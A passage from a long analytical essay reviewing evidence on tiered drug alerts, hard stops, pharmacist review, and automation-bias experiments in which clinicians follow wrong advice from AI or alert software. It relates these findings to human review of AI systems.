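After the Brigham replaced tiers that determined how the alert system responded with tiers that only labelled severity, clinicians ended up treating severe and moderate alerts almost identically. A more recent study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows large differences between tiers that determine the system's response. It examined 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions that software flagged during 2024 at an eye, ear, nose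 and throat hospital in Shanghai. Most were flagged for the dose, quantity or reason for treatment rather than for drug interactions.

| Tier | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions that were not issued |
|---|---|---|
| **Reminder** | Nothing | 0.99% (517 of 52,146) |
| **Warning** | Revise the prescription or document a reason | 54.2% (37,039 of 68,341) |
| **Mandatory** | Revise the prescription | 96.9% (3,321 of 3,427) |

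These differences don't all come from the tiers, because the hospital put different kinds of problem in each one. Reminders often concerned drugs prescribed for an unapproved or unusual purpose, and a specialist may have good reason to prescribe them that way. Warnings often concerned doses, which are easy to correct. One problem, the wrong dose of a nasal spray for children, accounted for 17,729 flagged prescriptions, and doctors did not go ahead with 85% of them. If all of these were in the warning tier, leaving them out would lower that tier's rate from 54% to about 43%.

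The nasal spray also shows that tiers depend on the rules behind them. The ordering software defaulted to "two sprays", meaning two in each nostril, the adult dose. The checking software interpreted this as two sprays in total, the correct dose for a child. It flagged only two to four of these prescriptions a month until pharmacists found the mismatch and corrected the rule in April. In May, it flagged 3,022. No tier could have stopped the earlier overdoses, because the software raised no alert for them.

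Evidence from a wider range of systems suggests that tiering does little when the alerts can't block an order. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts, excluding hard stops in order to study how prescribers respond when they are free to choose. Tiering by risk was one of the most common designs, along with requiring a reason for overrides and offering shortcuts for common corrections. None of these appeared to raise acceptance. Only tailoring alerts to people's roles did, mainly by sending some alerts to pharmacists.

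This is weak evidence against tiering, because the review compared different hospitals using different software, and many of the tiered systems had other features. Some also did more than label alerts, for example by interrupting only for high-priority ones. But the result is consistent with the Brigham's experience, and it makes Paterno's 29% versus 10% look more like an unusual success than a typical result.

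A hard stop in the top tier does not depend on the doctor's attention, because the hospital has decided in advance that nobody should prescribe the drug combination. Dayos similarly barred its AI agent from making security changes instead of assigning someone to approve them. This can be safer than relying on a reviewer, but it is not evidence that people review more carefully when the stakes are higher. It also works only for cases that an organisation can judge correctly without seeing the details. If a blocked combination is the best option for a particular patient, the hard stop causes harm by delaying or preventing treatment.

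Requiring a reason for each override slows doctors down without stopping them, and they can still type nonsense. The old Brigham system required a reason in its moderate tier and had an acceptance rate of 29.3%. The new system dropped the requirement and the rate fell to 7.5%, but so many other things changed that it's impossible to say how much removing the requirement contributed to the fall.

### Whether patients came to harm

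Paterno's, the Brigham's and Bayview's comparisons didn't measure harm to patients. They also didn't judge whether each override was appropriate, so some of the accepted alerts may have led doctors to change safe orders. Research on medication alerts often leaves out patient outcomes. Among the studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 10 of the 13 randomised trials and 48 of the 56 before-and-after studies didn't report them.

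Hospitals that lost their hard stops provide some indirect evidence. Wong and colleagues looked for harm after 43 overrides of alerts about "contraindicated" combinations in the Brigham's intensive care units and found none. But with so few cases, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 7%. Most of the overridden "contraindicated" alerts also concerned combinations that the old system had not blocked.

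*High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) reports on a larger sample from an academic health centre with a newly installed commercial system. Clinicians there overrode 193 (87.3%) of the alerts about interactions that had previously been hard stops. Using criteria set in advance, reviewers judged only 0.5% of these overrides appropriate, or about one.

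These figures imply that clinicians accepted about 28 alerts in the most severe tier and inappropriately overrode about 192. Even if every accepted alert pointed to a real problem, clinicians caught about 13% of the real problems that the software flagged in that tier. That is far below the 35% that tiering needed in the invented example to be safer than reviewing everything.

The 13% figure depends on whether it was correct to class nearly every override of a former hard stop as inappropriate. Harm records suggest that the reviewers' judgements had some basis. Among all the sampled overrides after which the patient received the drugs, harm followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones, a narrowly statistically significant difference. Because reviewers identified no harm after more than 90% of the inappropriate overrides, an individual clinician would rarely see a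 reason to change their practice.

### Sending alerts to pharmacists first

A hospital can send alerts to a pharmacist, who discards the irrelevant ones and contacts the prescriber about the rest, instead of asking prescribers to pay more attention. Among the systems Hussain and colleagues could compare, prescribers accepted 38.7% of advice from pop-ups that interrupted them and 61.6% of advice delivered in other ways.

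The second group contained only seven systems. Four sent alerts to pharmacists, two sent prescribers letters or faxes, and one waited for the prescriber to ask for a check. The pharmacists handled matters such as antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function, so the result may not carry over to drug interactions. Higher acceptance also doesn't mean prescribers were more attentive. They may have received better advice because a pharmacist had already removed the false alarms, or they may have found a colleague more persuasive and polite than a pop-up.

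All the percentages in the review come from studies that searched patients' records for later changes. A doctor who dismisses an alert and reduces the dose an hour later counts as having accepted it. In three studies that used both methods, searching records gave acceptance rates about twice as high as counting clicks in the alert itself. In one, the rate was 47% by records and 18% by clicks. The Brigham and Bayview studies used clinicians' immediate responses to alerts, so they may have missed many delayed corrections. But some doctors would have made the later changes without an alert.

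Pharmacists can filter out many false alarms before alerts reach prescribers. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites a study in which pharmacist filtering raised the positive predictive value of alerts from 20.1% to 71%. Prescribers in such a system would see about three false alarms in every ten alerts instead of eight, so they would have much better reason to take an alert seriously, which a new colour or label can't give them.

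The drawback is that someone else has to read the false alarms. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, ward pharmacists assessed 1,799 alerts and found that 105 (5.8%) were correct and relevant to the patient. These led to 86 interventions. The pharmacists also reviewed each patient's medication independently and made another 158 interventions, nearly two-thirds of the total, that no alert had prompted.

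Screening so many false alarms could also give pharmacists the same habits as the prescribers they protect. Pharmacists do have the advantage that checking drugs is their main job, and they don't have to finish writing the order. But a hospital needs enough pharmacists to review the alerts. At the Shanghai hospital, doctors who documented a reason for keeping a prescription flagged in the warning tier could have it sent to a pharmacist, if one was online. Pharmacists were involved in only 1,384 of the 123,914 flagged prescriptions. They had 30 seconds to respond before the system let a prescription proceed. They missed that deadline in 295 cases, or 21% of those sent to them, and 221 of these prescriptions were issued.

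## Randomised trials of alerts that block or demand an answer

If clinicians ignore even the most severe warnings, a hospital can set its software to block the orders that trigger them, or to require a response before the clinician can continue. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, led a randomised trial of each approach. Both trials began at the university's hospitals in August 2006 and tested alerts about combining warfarin with a drug that makes bleeding more likely.

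Some writers use "hard stop" both for alerts that block a prescriber and for alerts that only demand an answer. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, for example, applies the term to any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on, even if any answer lets them continue.

### Blocking warfarin with an antibiotic

The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raises the risk of bleeding in patients who take warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, Strom considers this one of the "very, very few" drug interactions that research has shown to matter.

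Strom's team randomised 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians. When clinicians in one group ordered the combination, they saw a pop-up saying that the software could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get around the block by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia or by phoning the pharmacist. The other group worked under standard practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination.

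Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 blocking alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 alerts (13.5%) under standard practice. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. A physician's blog post, *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), reports that one patient waited three days for the antibiotic, which infectious disease specialists had recommended, and another never received it. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin.

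Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. But the trial didn't evaluate patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the block prevented any bleeding.

The main measure was a poor guide to whether the block helped. If a clinician left a patient without a necessary drug for three days, that would count as a success because the clinician had not reordered the drug within ten minutes. The short window probably also made standard practice look worse than it was, because a prescription changed an hour later after a pharmacist's call would not have counted.

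The ethics board initially rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It later approved the trial on the condition that the researchers monitor patients for harm, and this monitoring uncovered the delays. A hospital that had switched on the block and counted only reorders would have recorded a fourfold improvement.

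### From acting wrongly to failing to act

When a clinician clicks through an ordinary alert without reading it, the patient still gets the drug. The block also relied on the clinician's attention, but if the clinician forgot about it, the patient went without the drug. Strom thought the delays probably happened because prescribers got distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacist, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

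David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued in an editorial that the patients who waited for the antibiotic faced a greater risk from the delay than from the drug combination. Doctors can manage the combination by testing the patient's blood clotting often, which is easy in a hospital.

If the clinicians who met the block had behaved like the control group, they would have held back about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The block therefore held back about 85 extra orders and caused four known delays, or about one delay for every 21 extra orders. It did more good than harm only if the average delay was less than about 21 times as harmful as letting one of those orders go ahead. Nobody measured either harm, and with only four known delays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5% of alerts.

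PDPC's matrix covers the probability and severity of harm from a decision, but not from waiting for one. An organisation that requires approval for its most dangerous decisions should also estimate the harm people could suffer while a decision awaits approval.

It also matters who has to phone whom. The block relied on a busy prescriber to phone the pharmacist, whereas under standard practice the pharmacist phoned the prescriber, so a distracted prescriber was less likely to leave a patient untreated. The hospitals abandoned the block (AHRQ PSNet, *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, 2016) and kept the pharmacist's call. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason. Strom would reserve hard stops for cases such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to someone who is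 pregnant.

### Demanding an answer

The other trial tested a milder measure for prescriptions combining warfarin with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts and followed them until December 2007. The control group saw the ordering software's commercial alert, a message box that required no response. The other group saw a customised alert that required a response. According to the trial's registration, *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the hypothesis was that having to pause and enter a reason would make clinicians less likely to prescribe the combination.

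The customised alert made no detectable difference. Clinicians gave up the order after 114 of 464 customised alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). Given the 28% in the control group, this interval is compatible with clinicians giving up the order after about 15% to 35% of customised alerts. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but one as large as the block's is very unlikely.

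This result also suggests that dropping the required reason for overrides explains little of the fall in acceptance at the Brigham.

Asking clinicians for reasons may achieve so little because they seldom give useful ones. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six Veterans Affairs medical centres. Prescribers had to give a reason for overriding any "critical" alert, but they left the field blank in 53% of cases, possibly because the software accepted a space as an answer. Only 20% of the critical overrides came with a reason that would help the pharmacist who checked the prescription next.

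Two hospitals in Riyadh used a menu of reasons instead. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed 4.2 million overrides there. Physicians chose "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 37.7% of them and "Physician Approved Override", which also gives no reason, for another 43.4%. They typed their own reason 13,461 times, but 68% of these entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

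Even so, pharmacists who checked the records of 37 overridden interaction alerts judged 31 of the overrides appropriate. The answers are a poor measure of attention, because a doctor with a good reason may see no point in typing it and a careless one can choose a plausible reason from a menu. At three seconds each, the Riyadh overrides would also have taken physicians about 3,500 hours.

Other prompts may work better. Hebrew SeniorLife's *Study Finds Simple EHR Alerts Help Doctors Safely Reduce Risky Medications* describes a randomised trial in which reminders based on behavioural science helped primary care doctors stop or taper potentially harmful drugs in older patients. Asking for fewer answers might also help. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* is the protocol for a trial that asks clinicians to justify an opioid prescription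 only if the patient has an elevated risk of overdose and the prescription itself is risky, for example because the dose is high. It has no results yet.

### Hard stops that track patients' infections

Several later studies of hard stops tracked infections as well as test orders. The tests were for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can cause serious diarrhoea. Some people carry it without being ill, and laxatives also cause diarrhoea, so testing a patient who has just taken a laxative can lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

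*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 652-bed academic hospital in New York State that first tried a warning clinicians could ignore when ordering certain tests. For six months, a physician also contacted everyone who ignored it and asked them to cancel the test. The hospital's standardised infection ratio didn't change, but it fell significantly after the hospital blocked these tests outright.

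Other hospitals let a specialist decide. Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*, studied a block at UNC Medical Center in North Carolina, where an earlier alert had had no effect. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) studied a similar block at UMass Memorial Medical Center. In *Diagnostic stewardship for Clostridioides difficile testing in an acute care hospital*, two urban hospitals required approval for every inpatient test, which cut the share of tests that didn't meet clinical criteria from 21.0% to 7.5%.

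| | Who could approve the test | Infections per 10,000 patient days before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UNC** | Physician from the antibiotic stewardship team | 5.2 | 4.1 (not statistically significant) |
| **UMass** | Infection control director or infectious disease consultant | 3.1 | 1.7 (alongside other measures) |
| **Two urban hospitals** | Infection prevention specialist | 8.8 | 7.7 (not statistically significant) |

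None of these studies was randomised, and the way infections are counted is a more basic flaw. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare facility-onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues, 2022) explains that US hospitals count these infections from laboratory results, whether or not the patient has symptoms. Blocking tests therefore lowers the count even if just as many patients are ill. AONL's *EMR ‘hard stop’ reduces CAUTI rates* reports a larger fall, of 86%, in urinary infections from catheters after five Detroit-area hospitals blocked inappropriate urine cultures. The same problem may affect this result, because hospitals use those cultures to diagnose the infections.

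The outcomes of patients who went without a test are more informative. At UNC, specialists refused 20 requests. None of those patients later received antibiotics for *C. difficile*, and the only one who needed a test during the same stay tested negative. Twenty patients are too few to rule out occasional harm. But *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections*, a larger study of a hard stop in Michigan, also found no reported adverse events from delayed testing.

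Waiting is less risky here than it was in Strom's trial. *C. difficile* causes only 10% to 20% of diarrhoea in hospital patients, and a clinician can often stop the laxative and see whether the diarrhoea clears up. A patient who needs an antibiotic for a serious infection can't wait in the same way.

### Is a block still human oversight?

One objection to hard stops is that they replace human oversight instead of strengthening it. This is correct if nobody can override the block, as at the hospitals with 100% acceptance rates. The system is then human-out-of-the-loop for that decision, even though all it can do is block.

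Letting a second person release the block restores oversight of individual cases, provided that person judges each request. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes hard stops that let a clinician continue after consulting a pharmacist or specialist. At UNC, the specialists approved 33 of the 53 requests they reviewed and refused 20. But clinicians bypassed them for another 32 tests, either getting approval from someone else or going ahead without any. The share of blocked tests that bypassed review fell from 53% in the first month to 33% in the sixth, as a senior physician emailed clinicians to ask why they had bypassed it.

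Doctors at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan needed a password from a pharmacist to override a contraindication alert, and the password changed daily. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, counted 170 distinct alerts in a year, of which doctors overrode 111 (65.3%). At Leuven, where doctors didn't have to ask a pharmacist for the password, they overrode 88.2% of the most severe alerts. The two hospitals blocked different drugs and counted alerts differently, so the difference is only weak evidence that involving a pharmacist helps.

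The Hokkaido system recorded when pharmacists issued passwords but not what they discussed with the doctors. The pharmacists may have examined each case or simply read out the password. Nasuhara and colleagues found no recorded incidents from the 111 overridden combinations, but with so few cases the true incident rate could be as high as about 3%. Some doctors also thought that clicking "cancel" would dismiss the alert, and learned only afterwards that they had cancelled the order.

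Having to ask a second person can also change clinicians' behaviour even if that person reviews nothing, because asking is a nuisance. At UMass, the block appeared 432 times and clinicians went on to run 79 tests. Rader and colleagues don't report how often in the other cases a specialist refused the request and how often the clinician never made one. If most clinicians gave up without asking, which tests were run depended on how determined the clinician was. This works if people give up mainly on things that patients don't need, but the four delays in Pennsylvania show that they sometimes give up on necessary treatment.

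These results suggest that making the approver in a human-in-the-loop AI system click again or type a reason will create a record but add little scrutiny. The same person still decides, with the same information and wish to finish. A second person can bring different knowledge and has less invested in the first decision. If the software contacts that person automatically, an urgent action is also less likely to sit waiting because the approver got distracted.

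The second person has to be available. At UMass, the block operated only from 7am to 5pm on weekdays, 50 of the 168 hours in a week, and clinicians could order the same tests freely the rest of the time. The second person also needs a manageable number of requests. The UNC specialists reviewed about two a week, and Hokkaido had 170 alerts from 268,622 prescriptions. One study in a review of hard stops covered by TechTarget attributed clinicians' acceptance of the blocks partly to their rarity. None of these hospitals tested a second reviewer who handles hundreds of requests a day.

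## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

Alert logs record how clinicians respond when software points to a suspected problem. A reviewer who approves an AI system's recommendations has to find problems that nobody has pointed out, and the logs don't list those. Researchers therefore plant errors or choose cases that a real system got wrong, leave the final decision to the clinician, and count how often the clinician follows the wrong advice. This is the most direct way to measure the detection rate.

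### Flawed advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT alongside their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

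Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

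These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were unaltered. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was twice the average gap, about 29 percentage points for the first-choice diagnosis. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

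The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap could come from missing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. In *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), Sánchez describes an earlier trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it. If good advice generally adds so little, most of the gap in Pakistan came from the errors. But the two trials used different cases and models, and the 50 physicians had to put their own questions to the model.

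### Cancers that the AI missed

An eye-tracking study from Nottingham did include an unaided comparison. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme examine 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the same people read the same mammograms with a commercial system that marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers chose the cases so that the system was wrong about nearly half of them:

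| | Correct without AI (median reader) | Correct with AI (median reader) |
|---|---|---|
| **14 cancers that the AI missed** | 71% | 39% |
| **14 healthy cases that the AI flagged** | 21% | 39% |

When working alone, the typical reader caught about ten of the 14 cancers the AI missed, but with the AI the typical reader caught only five or six. A hospital that tested its readers and its AI separately would therefore overestimate how safe they are together. If the AI missed 10% of cancers and readers caught 71% of those, as they did when working alone, 2.9% of all cancers would get past both. If readers caught only 39%, as they did with the AI, 6.1% would get past both.

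Readers also looked around slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer, fixating on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the detection rate nearly halved. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and decided not to recall the woman because the AI had not marked it. If so, telling them to search more thoroughly wouldn't help much.

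Readers cleared more of these healthy women when they saw the AI's false alarms than when they read alone, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone. Only two did so after seeing the AI's three marks, which had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Such low scores may have reassured readers by indicating only weak suspicion.

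A simpler explanation for both results is that readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The AI round always came second, so practice or a vague memory of the cases could have caused this change without any influence from the AI. The 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help test this explanation, because readers who had only become less willing to recall patients should have caught fewer of those too.

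Radiologists in Strasbourg were also better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cancers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to review marks made by a first reader, either a colleague or an AI system. Across both kinds of first reader, the radiologists corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%).

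When the first reader made a mistake, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high when that first reader was the AI. This is good evidence that radiologists don't always defer to machines. However, most of these corrections were of false alarms, and the radiologists also dismissed 13 marks that the AI had correctly placed on cancers. They may have trusted the AI less in general, without being better at telling when it was wrong.

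### Experience and its limits

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps clinicians decide what to do next for a patient. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

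| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced (11)** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced (11)** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced (5)** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A wrong rating isn't necessarily a missed cancer, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the better-looking ones from Nottingham. The experiment also had no unaided reading, so the drop from about 80% includes the loss of a correct hint and perhaps a difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms.

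When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating about twice as often as the others. This is some evidence that experience offers some protection, contrary to what Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention would suggest. Experts have stronger opinions of their own to weigh against the suggestion, even if they give it no more attention than novices do. But this group contained only five people, and the wrong suggestions still misled them more than half the time.

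Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Over-reliance may therefore not be specific to machines, in which case a warning that the advice comes from a fallible machine won't necessarily make people check it more.

### Prescribing with faulty alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested what happens when hospital drug alerts are wrong. They gave nine prescribing tasks on simulated software to 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each task included one drug that the patient should never have received. Three tasks had no alerts. In another three, an alert appeared for the dangerous drug. In the remaining three, the software missed the dangerous drug and warned about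 a safe one instead.

Students missed 49.1% of the dangerous drugs when they had no alerts, 8.3% when the alerts were correct, and 77.8% when the alerts were incorrect. They also left out the safe drug in 64.3% of the tasks with a false alarm, compared with 7.4% of the tasks without alerts. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check with the drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

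Each incorrect set of alerts combined a missed danger with a false alarm, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A student who had just dealt with a warning may have thought the problem in that task was solved. Software that gave no alert might have misled fewer students.

Software that flags most dangerous orders could still prevent more errors than it causes, so these results don't mean that hospitals should switch their alerts off. Students would miss 8.3% of the dangerous orders that the software flagged and 77.8% of the rest. If it flagged more than about 41% of dangerous orders, they would miss fewer in total than the 49.1% they missed without alerts. The 19 US systems that McEvoy and colleagues tested flagged 69% of high-priority drug pairs, which would be enough. This calculation leaves out the harm from unnecessary changes.

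Lyell and colleagues did not find worse automation bias in complex tasks, though they had expected to. When alerts were incorrect, students missed 79.2% of dangerous drugs in the simple tasks, which listed three drugs and six relevant facts, and 75.0% in the complex ones, which listed eight drugs and 17 facts. The difference was not statistically significant. Interrupting students with a dose calculation also made no detectable difference.

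The experiment is weak evidence that task complexity doesn't affect automation bias, because the complex tasks were barely harder than the simple ones. Without alerts, students missed 45.8% of dangerous drugs in the simple tasks and 48.3% in the complex ones. The result does suggest that automation bias can be severe even with only three prescriptions to check, and that a shorter list wouldn't have prevented it.

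Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checked prescriptions less when they had decision support, and that less checking was associated with more errors when the support was wrong. This fits the idea that people rely on the software instead of checking for themselves. However, Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

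A radiology experiment gives another comparison with unaided work. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed 90 chest X-rays to radiologists in four sessions, the first without AI. In the others, each X-ray came with a result that supposedly came from an AI system, but which the researchers had chosen themselves. Four cancers had the label "Normal". Three experiments thus compare how many problems clinicians caught alone and after software had missed them:

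| Experiment | Problem to find | Caught without support | Caught when the software missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lyell and colleagues** | Dangerous prescription | 51% | 22% |
| **Taib and colleagues** | Breast cancer | 71% | 39% |
| **Bernstein and colleagues** | Lung cancer | 97% | 67% to 79%, depending on the session |

Bernstein and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alberdi and colleagues with an earlier generation of mammography software. Readers who did not see the software's output recognised 46% of the cancers it had missed, while a separate group who saw the output recognised 21%.

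The detection rate fell in all four experiments, but it started from very different levels and never reached zero. The lung cancers were easy to see, and readers still caught most of them after the AI had called the X-ray normal. An organisation therefore can't apply a detection rate from one of these experiments to its own reviewers, but it could reasonably expect them to catch fewer errors than if they did the task themselves.

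### Why the laboratory figures don't carry over to practice

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in ordinary use. The advice was wrong in half the cases for the flawed-advice group in Pakistan, 47% of the Nottingham cases and 30% of Dratsch's main set. Researchers need this many errors because, at realistic rates, an experiment would need thousands of cases to produce a few.

The frequent errors in these experiments could push the results either way. People miss more when targets are rare, so reviewers in practice could do worse than these participants. They also have much longer to build trust than Dratsch's radiologists, who saw ten correct suggestions. On the other hand, frequent errors penalise participants for trust that would be sensible in practice. In the Nottingham set, the AI had wrongly cleared 14 of the 20 cases it treated as free of cancer, whereas in real screening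 an unmarked mammogram is nearly always normal.

A test set full of errors also can't show whether people do better with AI overall. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that AI support improved radiologists' accuracy in another eye-tracking study of mammography and helped them focus on suspicious areas. A system can easily raise the total number of cancers found while lowering the share of its own misses that readers catch, and risk-based oversight depends on readers catching those misses.

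The participants knew they were in a study and that no patient would suffer from their mistakes. They may have tried less hard than they would at work, although some people try harder when a researcher is watching. The samples were also small, with 5 to 27 radiologists in each imaging experiment.

Sessions lasting a few hours also can't capture slow changes in skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those without AI in the three months afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may explain the fall. If the fall reflects lost skill, short experiments overestimate the detection rate of people who have worked with AI for a long time.

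### Do higher stakes make people check harder?

Tiering depends on reviewers taking more care when they know a decision is dangerous. None of these experiments tests whether they do, because none compares clinicians who thought the stakes were high with clinicians who thought they were low. Sánchez's review doesn't describe any experiment that makes this comparison, though it covers only a selection of the research.

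A pharmacist classed one of the dangerous drugs in Lyell's experiment as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant, but Lyell and colleagues don't report detection rates for each class. Those rates wouldn't show how reviewers respond to a tier label, because the students learned how severe an error was only by finding it, whereas a tier label tells reviewers before they start. A better experiment would give everyone the same cases and the same wrong advice, and randomly label half of the cases as high-risk.

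Researchers have studied accountability more than stakes. The two are related because a reviewer who expects to be held responsible for a mistake has more to lose from it. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests that feeling accountable for one's decisions can reduce automation bias.

Bernstein's experiment is the closest to a test with clinicians. In one session, the researchers told radiologists that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that they would be deleted. Both sessions used the same X-rays and the same wrong results:

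| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancers missed after the AI called them normal** | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| **Healthy patients sent for a scan after the AI called them abnormal** | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

Radiologists agreed with the AI's false alarms more often when they thought there would be a record (p = 0.03). The difference in missed cancers was not statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists feel safer agreeing with the AI when someone could later discover that they had overruled it. If this is right, accountability can make automation bias worse by encouraging people to make the decision that is easiest to defend.

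However, the analysis included only five radiologists and eight false alarms, or 40 readings per session, so a gap of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. The researchers had also told everyone that they would compare the radiologists' performance, so the radiologists all had some reason to be careful, but wrong results still misled them.

Experiments outside medicine have found different effects of holding people accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated aid in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding airline pilots accountable in a flight simulation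 had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did differ from the rest, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

Researchers can summarize even a single experiment in opposite ways. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability improves performance. Lyell and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study among attempts to counter automation bias that had little success.

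These findings may differ because accountability helps when people have to answer for being wrong, but backfires when they have to answer for disagreeing with the machine. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with clinicians. The distinction matters for tiering because organisations tend to keep more detailed records of their riskiest decisions, and an approver who would have to explain a rejection but not an approval has a reason to approve.

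### Training, judging first and other remedies

A training course in AI didn't stop wrong advice from misleading physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial in Pakistan. But they had all taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. Lyell and colleagues report that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias, including training, prompts to verify and practice with failing automation, had mostly been disappointing.

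Asking clinicians to form their own opinion before they see the advice sounds more promising. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first, particularly if it came with an explanation from a language model. But more deference is harmful only when the advice is wrong, so this result alone doesn't show that judging first leads to better decisions.

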